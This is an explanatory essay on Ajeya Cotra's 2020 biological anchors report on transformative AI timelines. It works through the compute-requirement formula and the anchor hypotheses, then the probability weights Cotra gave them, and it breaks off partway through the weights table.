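# How the biological anchors forecast weighed whether existing AI methods would suffice

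## The forecast and the question its weights answer

The biological anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), forecasts when an AI developer could first afford to train a system with as large an effect on the world as the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose funding includes work on the risks of advanced AI. She takes the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and uses it to estimate how much computation would be needed to train a comparable machine with the methods of 2020. She then estimates when someone could first afford that much computation.

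The project grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters, though Cotra describes the conclusions as her own. She did most of the work between about May 2019 and July 2020, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). That period began three months after the release of the language model GPT-2 and ended one month after the release of GPT-3. After an internal review, she posted the draft on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. In the post, she warned readers that she had put most of her effort into the structure of the framework and that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". She also asked them not to share the key graphs on social media, since the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

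Open Philanthropy could use a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive to decide what to fund. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said that the threshold that mattered most for its decisions was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, the organisation would move money towards AI risk and could make quite specific bets, because it would probably already know which institutions and which kinds of model would matter. If the technology were 40 to 80 years off, slower and broader projects, such as work with high school students, would look better. The organisation had been betting on the nearer case since at least 2016, when its Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Cotra's forecast was one of several attempts to check that bet. Another, *Report on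 semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, was written for the same funder and estimates the date by a different method.

Cotra traces forecasts based on biology to Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others in the 1990s. They estimated the computing power of the brain, extrapolated the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI once that much computing power cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. This reasoning gave dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objects that a computer able to run an intelligent program is of little use until someone finds the program. Finding it may take far more computing power than running it, and her report is mostly an attempt to estimate how much.

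### What would have to be trained

Transformative AI (TAI) is software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra defines this change in terms of economic growth. TAI makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. The definition doesn't specify the software's internal structure. Open Philanthropy wanted a term that would avoid arguments over whether the system is one program or many, or whether it has feelings.

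To meet this standard, a model trained in 2020 would have had to double the world economy by about 2024. Cotra sees two ways a model could do that. It could take over so many kinds of jobs that large parts of the economy would almost immediately run at the speed of machine workers. Or it could serve as an automated scientist and engineer, fast enough to deliver some other transformative technology within a couple of years. She thinks either would require the model to learn unfamiliar material about as efficiently as a person does. GPT-3 fell far short of this. It had processed the equivalent of roughly 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that consists of working with language.

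Cotra forecasts when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would have the transformative effect if copied and deployed everywhere. This is narrower than forecasting when TAI will arrive. TAI could come earlier if a collection of specialised models did the job together, or if programmers wrote part of the system by hand. It could come later if developers had the computation but lacked suitable training data or simulated environments for the model to practise in.

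A model acquires its abilities through training. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of the report for lay readers, gives the example of a network that learns to sort photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. The network starts in a random state, guesses at an image, receives the right answer, and adjusts its internal settings (the parameters) to do slightly better next time. After a million images, it sorts well. A training run is this whole process from start to finish, and it costs more when the model is larger or needs more experience.

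The forecast measures computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a machine's speed. A machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) for a little over three years performs about 1e23 FLOP. The most computation-heavy training run of 2019 used roughly that much. It trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, and Cotra puts its cost at about $1 million. The quantities in the forecast differ so much that they are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Cotra's probability distribution for the computation TAI would need spans about 22 OOMs.

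### Two halves

The model has two parts. The first is a probability distribution over the 2020 compute requirement, the least training compute that would produce TAI with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. The second is a forecast of what a developer could afford in each later year, based on the price of computation, the amount someone is willing to spend on one training run, and algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

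They fit together in one inequality. Let R be the 2020 compute requirement. For a given year, let P be the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, S the dollars available for the largest training run, and A the factor by which better algorithms have cut the requirement since 2020. A transformative model is affordable in that year if

R / A ≤ P × S, or equivalently R ≤ A × P × S.

The right-hand side of the second form is effective compute: physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. The forecast for any year is then the share of the distribution over R that lies at or below that year's effective compute. Take some invented numbers. If R is 1e33 FLOP, the largest budget is $1 billion, a dollar buys 1e19 FLOP and algorithms have improved a hundredfold, then effective compute is 1e30 FLOP and the developer is still three OOMs short. (Cotra's own version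 is a little more complicated, because she lets the room for algorithmic progress differ with the hypothesis about R.)

An error in either half moves the date, and it is impossible to tell from the date alone which half is wrong. A forecast date can be twenty years too late because R was too high, or because R was about right and spending grew faster than assumed. Only the first error would be relevant to what 2020 methods could do.

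### What counts as a 2020 method

An architecture is the layout of a network, such as the transformer design behind GPT-3. "Algorithm" here mainly means the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes them slightly after each batch of examples. The 2020 compute requirement assumes that architectures and algorithms stay roughly as they were in 2020, but it allows models of any size and training tasks that nobody had tried. Cotra's candidates for such tasks include having a population of agents compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several years of subjective time, and having models learn from human ratings of their work.

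The phrase also allows for some development, which Cotra puts at about two to five years of research effort. One way TAI could need unexpectedly little compute is if researchers beat existing trends in how much data a model needs by a wide margin in that time. Such a gain would count towards the 2020 requirement. She thinks it unlikely, partly because SGD had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient with data. An improvement that arrives in 2035 would count as algorithmic progress, in the other half of the model.

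So the requirement, R, is how much computation a capable team would have needed in 2020 if it had been given as much as it wanted, along with the data and training environments to use it on. Nobody could run this experiment. Karnofsky estimates that training a model somewhat larger than the brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars at the prices of his day, far more than the wealth of the world. Cotra therefore has to use indirect evidence about R, and she looks for it in brains.

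### From whether to how much

People had long argued over whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was enough to reach human-level AI. Cotra told Filan that predictions of when it would arrive had clustered at two extremes. Some people thought that computers had already matched the brain and that AI could arrive any day. Others thought deep learning could not get there, and so put the date perhaps seventy years away. She thought both groups were too confident, given how little anyone knew.

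The two camps disagree about the size of the 2020 compute requirement, R. The optimists believe that R is close to what developers could already buy in 2020. The sceptics believe that it is enormous, or that no amount of computation would be enough. R could also fall anywhere in the many orders of magnitude between these views, in which case 2020 methods would work, but nobody could afford the computation for years or decades. Saying that deep learning is enough means little without an estimate of R, since with enough computation even a very wasteful search might find an intelligent program.

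Cotra gives an example of a failure that may reflect too little training compute rather than a limit of the method. A person can learn an unfamiliar video game in a few hours, and in 2020 no model had convincingly shown that it could do the same. Cotra estimated that training a fairly small model, with less capacity than a mouse's brain, to learn new games as quickly as people do would take about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at a price she calls optimistic for 2020. That is about 200 times the compute used for AlphaStar, and the skill has little commercial value, so it is unsurprising that nobody had trained such a model. The argument is fair, but one could use it to explain away almost any failure at small scale until someone pays for the large run.

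The disputed claim, which can be called paradigm sufficiency, is that methods of the kind in use at a stated date would produce TAI if scaled up. The claim must specify a date because "deep learning" covers different techniques in 2020 and in 2026. To be useful in a forecast, it must also specify a scale, because someone may firmly believe that these methods would suffice at 1e40 FLOP while doubting that they would at 1e30 FLOP.

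Karnofsky considers the outright denial of paradigm sufficiency, the view that trial-and-error training will never yield human reasoning, however large the model. He thinks this could be right but would not bet on it. He doubts that there is a stable line between pattern recognition and true understanding, and he is unimpressed by critics' record of predicting what AI systems would find hard. He adds that a need for breakthroughs would not by itself make the forecast too early, since researchers have decades to find them. This last point supports the forecast's date but not the 2020 requirement. If a fundamental discovery in 2035 led to TAI in 2045, the forecast would look good, but the methods of 2020 might still have been insufficient at any affordable scale.

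Cotra's weights represent her view of how much compute would be needed. She spreads most of her probability for the 2020 compute requirement, R, over six hypotheses: a lifetime anchor, a genome anchor, an evolution anchor, and three neural network hypotheses, which assume short, medium and long training horizons. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution over R, and its weight is the probability that R is distributed roughly as that hypothesis predicts. She reserves the rest for the case that R is larger than any of the six would suggest.

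### The dates that came out

The model combines the weighted mixture with the affordability forecast and gives a 10% chance that a transformative model is affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Epoch AI's 2022 visual summary, *Grokking bioanchors*, puts the chance by 2100 at about 78%. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and put the chance of TAI by 2036 at roughly 15%. Karnofsky's summary gives slightly different numbers (more than 10% by 2036 and even odds around 2055), but differences of this size hardly matter when the model's spread is so wide.

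She thought the curve's probabilities were too high for the near term and too low for the distant future. In the near term, regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could hold up a project that had enough compute. By the distant future, as Epoch AI summarise her view, the field would probably have found ways to reach TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an early 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the forecast's premises held up impressively but its median date was about twenty years too late. It says that most dates now under discussion fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that the people who still give much later dates are mainly those who expect the present paradigm to fail.

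## How each hypothesis turns a biological quantity into a compute estimate

The three neural network hypotheses combine the speed of the brain with what researchers knew in 2020 about training networks, and they drive Cotra's views more than the other three do. They share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs. H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds of experience go into each example. So H × K × P^α is the total experience in training, in subjective seconds, and multiplying it by F gives the training compute in FLOP.

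F comes from the brain, but the number of examples comes from theory and from records of how existing networks learn. Epoch AI points out that the neural network hypotheses don't really correspond to any process in nature. These hypotheses estimate the compute needed to train a model as good as the brain, rather than the compute it took to train the brain itself.

### The size of the model

A subjective second is the amount of model processing that corresponds to one second of human experience. In an example of Cotra's that Epoch AI quote, people read about three or four words per second, so a language model completes one subjective second for every three or four words it processes, however fast it does so. A model that performs a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain but also reads a thousand times as fast does the same amount of computation per subjective second as a person.

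Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s. It draws on Carlsmith (2020), an investigation for Open Philanthropy of how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's abilities. She multiplies this estimate by ten because she judges the architectures of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain's, which gives an F of about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. This adjustment is rough and rests partly on a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies tend to use ten to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

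To get from F to P, Cotra estimates how much computation each parameter requires. In a typical network, each parameter uses 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). She expects a model working at human speed to need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second, for several reasons. Synapses, the connections between neurons, fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second. If each pass handled one word, a few passes per second would match the pace of speech (about 2.5 words per second) or reading (about 4). Matching human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds would take four to ten passes per second.

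Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 1e16 would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra settles on a ratio of about 30, a little above the middle, because researchers would try to limit the number of parameters to reduce the data needed. That makes P about 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. The ratio describes the networks people were building and need not hold for others. Mixture-of-experts models, for instance, use only a small fraction of their parameters in each pass.

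That leaves the number of examples. Larger models need more data, and Cotra assumes that the need grows as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent α of about 0.8. Doubling the parameters then requires about 74% more examples. (In 2022 Jacob Hilton noted, in a comment on nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that newer results pointed to an exponent of 1.)

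Because P is tied to F, an error in the brain estimate leads to a larger error in the estimate of training compute. If the brain performs ten times as many FLOP/s as Cotra thinks, the model needs ten times as much computation for each second of training. It also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs about six times as many examples. The training run therefore takes about sixty times as much computation.

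### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is how much experience a model needs to get feedback from one training example. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence. It must process the whole sentence before its answer can be right or wrong, so the horizon is about the length of the sentence. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, so its horizon is less than a subjective second. A model trying to prove a theorem or write a novel might work for a few subjective years before a human judges the result.

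In the formula, compute is proportional to H, so training takes a thousand times as much compute if feedback comes a thousand times less often. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

The horizon can be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system learned to play at a high level with a horizon of only about two minutes. Cotra attributes this largely to its skill in fast combat, which made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

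H is easy to confuse with the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR (2026) define theirs as the amount of uninterrupted human labour that a finished model can replace with a 50% success rate, and put it at around 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a wide margin of error. H describes how often a model gets feedback during training, so a model with a short H could in principle have a long time horizon.

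### Why learning to learn might need long horizons

Cotra argues for a long H because she requires a transformative model to learn about as efficiently as a person. SGD learns far less efficiently than that. Professional StarCraft or Dota players generally train for a few years, while AlphaStar trained for 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI's system for 7,000 subjective years of Dota.

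She doesn't expect researchers to design a far better algorithm by hand within a few years, so she looks to meta-learning, in which a simple algorithm such as SGD searches for a model that has its own internal way of learning. This learned method may be far more sophisticated than the algorithm that found it. Training would still be slow and use a great deal of data, but the resulting model could learn new skills quickly.

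Cotra's best guess is that natural selection produced human learning in a similar way. Many animals can learn things their ancestors never had to do. Dogs, for example, can learn over several months to guide the blind, herd sheep or find drugs. She thinks selection probably shaped the brain's architecture, childhood development, and mechanisms of attention and motivation over hundreds of millions of generations, so that animals would learn well. For much of that time, a generation lasted several months or years. If selection took about a generation to favor a good learner over a slightly worse one, researchers might also need months or years of subjective time to tell which of two similar models learns better. All of that time would count as one training example.

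The argument takes the length of a generation from evolution, but not the amount of computation evolution used. It still assumes that training uses SGD and that the number of examples follows the scaling law. Cotra describes the result as a naive default, and she is right not to claim more for it, because natural selection acted on an animal's learning only through its survival and offspring, whereas researchers can give a model short tests.

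She gives several reasons why H might be much shorter:

- People can reward behaviour that they know will pay off later. Adults do this when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A small amount of such feedback could train a separate reward model, which could then judge the main model's behaviour many times over.
- Developers could train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays board games, learned in roughly this way.
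- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones. A large enough model that trains on sums of increasing length would probably end up with the general rules of arithmetic.
- Some valuable work comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist spends hours or days assessing a company, and a model could learn that part of the job without learning to manage relationships that last for years.
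- Long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Cotra imagines a simulated body that must learn to control its limbs and must also discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Controlling the limbs is hard, but feedback comes at every step. "Go left" takes 10,000 steps to test but is trivial to represent. If the limbs need a million examples and the direction needs ten, the average horizon is only about 1.1 steps.

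Some later evidence suggests that skills carry over from shorter tasks to longer ones. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer and harder ones without further training. The tasks were Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. These are far shorter than the months or years in Cotra's argument, so the result supports the general idea but doesn't show how far it extends.

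Cotra expects that making full use of these shortcuts will take a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she finds a horizon of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She adds that a more accurate model would shift probability towards short horizons over time. This makes it harder to say what the 2020 compute requirement covers, because a trick that shortens the horizon in 2030 may be a small addition to 2020 methods or a new method.

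### Short, medium and long

Cotra divides the possible values of H into three ranges, one for each neural network hypothesis. Each range spans three orders of magnitude, and she treats each order of magnitude within a range as equally likely.

- The short range runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), with a median of 32 seconds. The median compute requirement is about 1e31 FLOP.
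- The medium range runs from 17 minutes to a million seconds (about 1.7 weeks), with a median of 8.8 hours. The median requirement is about 3e34 FLOP.
- The long range runs from 1.7 weeks to a billion seconds (about 32 years), with a median of one year. The median requirement is about 1e38 FLOP.

Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the start of the long range, but this must be a slip. The range would then span about four and a half orders of magnitude, and its median would be about two months instead of a year.

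Customer service is one of Cotra's examples of work that a short-horizon model could learn. A developer would first train a language model on a large body of text, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally on people's ratings of its answers. The horizon would be at most a few minutes, the length of many calls, and probably much less, because most of the training would go into producing sensible English. She thinks such networks could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people did in 2020. That would be a large effect, though far short of a tenfold increase in economic growth.

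In a long-horizon training run, each example would last months or years of subjective time, so developers would have to run the model at thousands of forward passes per second to finish training at all. People could give feedback on only a tiny fraction of what the model did.

Real training would probably mix short and long horizons, and Cotra describes three views of how they would average out. On one view, nearly all the compute goes to learning to predict what comes next, and the model then needs very little extra training to apply what it has learned, so H is short. On another view, some fixed share of the examples must be long, and those examples use most of the compute. If 1% of the examples last a year and the rest take almost no time, the average is still more than three and a half days, well into the medium range.

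The remaining view is that each longer timescale needs fewer examples than the one before. Suppose that a share q of the examples has a horizon of one second, a share q of the remainder has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, with the last timescale taking the rest. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody had a way to measure q, but lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 multiplies the compute requirement by about 150,000.

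Cotra was initially most sympathetic to the view that long examples dominate, but ended up very unsure. She found that different intuitions on this point explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she spoke to.

Later work hasn't made H much easier to estimate. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a 2023 study of reinforcement learning (training by reward), supports part of the formula. It found that compute still grows as a power of model size, with an exponent similar to the one for language models. It also found that the multiplier in front, which includes H, can vary a lot between environments. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, which summarises research done at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the compute for TAI, because it is too difficult to measure accurately and because techniques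 such as curriculum learning, where a model starts on easy tasks and moves to harder ones, can reduce the compute needed by an unknown amount.

### One estimate worked by hand

The medium-horizon estimate needs a value for K, and Cotra uses 1,700 in her example of a model that learns new video games.

1. Raise the number of parameters to the power α: (3e14)^0.8 is about 3.8e11.
2. Multiply by K to get the number of examples: 1,700 × 3.8e11 is about 6.5e14, or roughly two per parameter.
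3. Multiply by the median horizon of 3.2e4 subjective seconds: the model needs about 2e19 subjective seconds of experience, or 650 billion years.
4. Multiply by F: 2e19 × 1e16 gives 2e35 FLOP.

This is about seven times Cotra's reported median of 3e34 FLOP. The same steps give 2e32 FLOP for the short horizon, which is twenty times her median, and 2e38 FLOP for the long horizon, which is twice her median.

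The unevenness probably comes from rounding. Successive median horizons differ by a factor of a thousand, so the compute medians should too, at about 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 FLOP. Cotra's text gives 1e31 for the short horizon and 1e38 for the long one, while Epoch AI gives 1e32 and 1e37. Both pairs look like 3e31 and 3e37 rounded in opposite directions. If so, the hand calculation is consistently six or seven times too high.

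That factor most likely comes from the number of examples. Cotra combines probability distributions for F, P, K and α rather than multiplying their central values, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians when the distributions are lopsided or when K and α depend on each other. The central value of K may also not be 1,700. A value of about 250 would reproduce the medium-horizon median. Either way, the discrepancy is less than one OOM, which is small compared with the three OOMs that each range of horizons covers.

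The video game example also has a misprint. Cotra assumes a model with 3e9 parameters that performs 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, but her printed calculation uses 1e11 for both, which would give about 4e26 FLOP. Her stated result of 2e25 FLOP is correct for 3e9 parameters.

### The genome anchor

Evolution searched through genomes, which contain instructions for growing brains but are far smaller than the brains themselves. The genome anchor assumes that researchers could search a similarly small space. The model still performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, but it has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8, which is 400,000 times fewer than in the neural network hypotheses. By the scaling law, it needs about 30,000 times fewer examples.

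The horizon has to be long, because the hypothesis treats training as a search much like evolution's. Epoch AI explain that feedback on whether a particular genome is any good tends to be sparse, and that this is why there are no short and medium versions of the anchor. Cotra uses horizons from 1 to 32 subjective years, with an average of about five. The median requirement is about 3e33 FLOP, a little below the medium-horizon estimate. (Working it by hand with K = 1,700 gives about 4e34, again too high, this time by a factor of twelve.)

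Cotra is quite sceptical of one reading of the hypothesis, that researchers could design such a compact architecture within a few years. Ordinary networks perform up to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and this one would have to perform millions. She sees designing one as a big step away from machine learning and towards ordinary programming, since researchers would have to build in much more knowledge of how a brain works. If the step were easy, they would probably have taken it already to save on training costs. Even if they found a suitable architecture, there is little evidence that SGD could search it effectively.

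*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, a 2021 response to the forecast, is also sceptical of the genome anchor and refers readers to a comparison between the genome and a program's code. That fits Cotra's objection. If a genome is more like code that someone has to write than like parameters that SGD can adjust, its size is weak evidence of how much training a network needs.

Cotra finds another reading more plausible, in which developers would train an ordinary large network and the size of the genome would indicate how much of the training has to use long horizons. Perhaps most of what a brain needs to know can be learned from quick feedback, and only a small core, comparable in size to the genome, needs examples that last for years.

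Cotra still has doubts, because on either reading she would expect meta-learning to have worked better by 2020. A mouse has about as much DNA as a person, so suppose that a model about as capable as a mouse has to learn 7.5e8 parameters' worth of long-horizon behaviour, with one hour-long example for each parameter. Training it would cost around $2.7 million (Cotra gives $2.25 million), compared with $200 million for the video game model under the usual assumptions. Despite various attempts, nobody had used meta-learning to train a model that could learn complex new skills, which Cotra regards as substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

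The evidence is weaker than it looks because the two cost estimates use different assumptions about data. The video game model has only four times as many parameters as the genome has bytes. If both followed the scaling law, the genome version would cost about a third as much, or nearly $80 million. The gap is much larger in Cotra's comparison, mainly because she assumes one example per parameter for the genome, while the formula gives about 22 for the ordinary network. As with the $200 million run, nobody had much commercial reason to pay for the genome version.

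### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the simplest of the estimates. An intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 1e24 FLOP in that time, only about ten times as much as AlphaStar's training run. If machine learning were as efficient as human learning, the compute requirement would be roughly 1e24 FLOP.

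Even if this is the right anchor, Cotra thinks 1e24 is too low. Existing models had trained on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime (about 100 lifetimes for GPT-3, 200 for OpenAI's Dota system and 10,000 for AlphaStar) without becoming transformative. Babies may also start life with a grasp of faces, language or simple physics, which a model would have to acquire.

Christiano's comparison of technology with nature suggests a large adjustment too. Cotra likens the running of a brain to the energy that a natural object uses, and the growth of a brain over a lifetime to the energy it takes to make the object in the first place. Human technologies compare worse on manufacture, where they tend to be 1,000 to 100,000 times as costly as their natural counterparts. Somewhat arbitrarily, as she says, she moves the estimate up by three OOMs, to a median of 1e27 FLOP. She leaves a long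 tail of higher values in case a thousand times the computation of a childhood isn't enough. (The median rises to about 1e28 once she removes levels of compute that developers could already afford.)

This estimate is still far below those of the other hypotheses. With a model of the usual size and a horizon of one second, the hand calculation gives more than 6e30 FLOP, several thousand times as much. Cotra sees two ways the lower figure could be right and considers both unlikely. The model could be much smaller than a brain, at 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, and learn from feedback every few seconds. Its architecture would then have to be at least a thousand times as efficient as the one natural selection produced. Alternatively, a brain-sized model could learn from far less data than existing trends imply.

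Her other objection is economic. If the lifetime anchor were right, there would be a good chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies could have afforded that, but none had done it. World economic growth would also have to jump from about 3% a year to about 30% with almost nothing in between, whereas most technologies improve more gradually. The point about spending is persuasive only if companies had some idea of what a larger run would produce, because a company that did not expect a transformative model would have had no reason to pay for one.

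### The six medians

The medians below are Cotra's own, before she removes low levels of compute. The table includes the evolution anchor for comparison.

| Hypothesis | What it assumes about 2020 methods | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | They can learn from about a thousand times the computation of a human childhood | 1e27 |
| Short-horizon neural network | Scaled-up networks can become transformative with feedback every few seconds or minutes | 1e31 |
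| Genome anchor | Only a core the size of the genome needs examples that last for years, or researchers can design a similarly compact architecture | 3e33 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Scaled-up networks need examples that last from minutes to days | 3e34 |
| Long-horizon neural network | Scaled-up networks need examples that last from weeks to years, with no shortcut | 1e38 |
| Evolution anchor | They are about as efficient as natural selection starting from the first neurons | 1e41 |

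## How the probability was divided among the hypotheses

The six medians run from 1e27 to 1e41 FLOP, so the forecast depends heavily on how much probability each hypothesis receives. Cotra told Filan that setting these weights was the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise. Nearly all the criticism she had received was about the weights, and hardly anyone argued that a particular anchor should be higher or lower. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would prove right, and others thought that anything that used much less computation than evolution would probably fail.

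The weights also matter because all the spread in the forecast's dates comes from the distribution over the 2020 compute requirement, R. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 critique, notes that Cotra used single best guesses for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending, although she tried other values in a sensitivity analysis. According to the critique, the distribution over R gives non-negligible probability to everything from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP.

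### What a weight means

A hypothesis's weight is the probability that R falls roughly where the hypothesis predicts. Cotra counts a hypothesis as working out if a training run uses compute squarely within its range, even if the run looks nothing like the method she used to derive that range.

The evolution anchor, for example, could be right without anyone simulating natural selection. Developers might need an ordinary network that performs 1e18 FLOP per subjective second, a hundred times Cotra's central estimate. By the scaling formula, that network would need about 40 times as many examples and so about 4,000 times as much compute. With long horizons, training it would take around 4e41 FLOP, close to the evolution anchor's median.

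On the broad reading, the hypotheses overlap. The medians of the genome anchor and the medium-horizon hypothesis are only one OOM apart, and each distribution is several OOMs wide, so a run of 1e34 FLOP would count for both. But the weights add up to 100%, which makes sense only if the hypotheses exclude one another. It is easier to treat the weights as how Cotra divides her belief about which line of reasoning is the best guide to R. Her reasons fit this interpretation, since most of them are about how training might work. For example, she gives the genome anchor less weight because she doubts that researchers could design such a compact network, which has little bearing on whether some other kind of run would take 3e33 FLOP.

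### Working down from the top

Cotra first assigned a 10% chance that R is larger than any of the six hypotheses would suggest, which left 90% for the evolution anchor or something requiring less computation. She thought someone could defend a figure closer to 25% instead of 10%, but she didn't see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

Her main reason was that machine learning had already made progress on abilities that natural selection strongly favoured, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with far less compute than evolution used. She estimates that our ancestors collectively performed about 1e25 FLOP every second, so AlphaStar's entire training run used about as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which biologists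 believe were tiny and resembled jellyfish.

She also saw obvious ways to improve on natural selection. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals the environment can support, and is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Luck strongly affects which animals survive and breed, whereas researchers could design cleaner tests of the behaviour they wanted.

Cotra thought most experts who doubted that machine learning would ever produce TAI had never considered a training run this large. It would take almost 20 orders of magnitude more compute than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. An expert could be very pessimistic about every run anyone was likely to attempt and still have no good reason to be confident that this one would fail.

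These arguments are strongest for abilities that machines already had and weaker for learning unfamiliar skills quickly. Cotra thinks a transformative model would need this ability, which nobody had yet managed to train. Her 10% has to cover the possibility that it is much harder to find than vision or movement.

Cotra next assigned a combined 80% probability that the long-horizon hypothesis, or one of those that require less compute, would be enough. She thinks the long-horizon hypothesis errs on the conservative side, since it assumes no shortcuts.

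R could still be larger if SGD, and any other method researchers could develop in a few years, kept getting stuck before finding a transformative model. It could also be larger if the method worked but required a model many OOMs larger than a brain, or vastly more than ten examples per parameter.

Cotra considered both of these possible but saw no strong reason to expect either. SGD had already produced a wide variety of useful behaviour, including language modelling, which many transformative tasks would probably draw on. Models' failure to learn new skills quickly might be due to their size, as in her video game example. Her framework also implied that the models of 2020 should be substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her. This is a weak test, though, because there is no agreed way to compare a language model's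 abilities with a bee's.

Cotra gave a combined 80% to the long-horizon hypothesis and those requiring less computation. She could see how someone might give them about a third, but not much less. This leaves a lot of room for disagreement. If someone gives them 33% and raises the chance that R exceeds all six hypotheses to 25%, the evolution anchor gets the remaining 42%. The median of R then moves into the evolution anchor's range, several orders of magnitude above where Cotra's own weights put it, although she finds both changes understandable.

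### The cheaper hypotheses

Cotra divided the 80% among five hypotheses. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because of her doubts about data and cost. She told Filan she had heard arguments that learning to be a complete human might be different. According to these arguments, a model with the right curriculum might pick up the basics quickly and then start learning in some way more efficient than SGD. She gave some weight to the judgement of people who believed this, but they didn't convince her.

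Filan asked whether developmental psychology could help choose between the lifetime and evolution anchors, since psychologists have long debated how much of the mind is innate. Cotra had deliberately stayed out of that literature because she expected it to be a mess, and she thought its bearing on the question was complicated. People might learn most of their behaviour after birth, but with a very efficient learning method that took evolution a long time to find. In that case, the blank-slate view would be roughly right about what people know, but a machine without that method would still need far more than a lifetime of computation.

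She gave the short-horizon hypothesis 20% because the shortcuts might together make the effective horizon much shorter than the default. Several researchers had also told her that prediction could plausibly account for most of the compute used in training.

Cotra gave the genome anchor 10%, mainly because it might indicate how much of the training needs long horizons, which was the more plausible way to interpret it. She told Filan that she had also looked at attempts to train in two stages, such as neural architecture search, in which a program searches for a good network design. These attempts didn't seem to have worked very well.

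Cotra considered the medium-horizon hypothesis the most likely and gave it 30%. A model that learns from feedback over hours or days should be able to do substantially more valuable work than one that learns from feedback over seconds or minutes. The medium-horizon hypothesis also relies less on the shortcuts than the short-horizon one. If learning to learn naturally has a horizon of several months, the shortcuts need to shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude to reach the medium range, compared with five or six for the short range.

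These four weights add up to 65%, which leaves 15 percentage points of the 80% for the long-horizon hypothesis. The evolution anchor got the 10 points between 80% and 90%.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Cumulative weight | Cotra's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 5% | Models need far more examples than people do, and companies could already have afforded most of the compute |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 25% | Shortcuts may work very well, and prediction may dominate the cost of training |
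| Genome anchor | 10% | 35% | The architecture is unlikely, but the genome may indicate how much long-horizon training a model needs |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | 65% | Feedback over hours or days allows more valuable work, and moderately good shortcuts would be enough |
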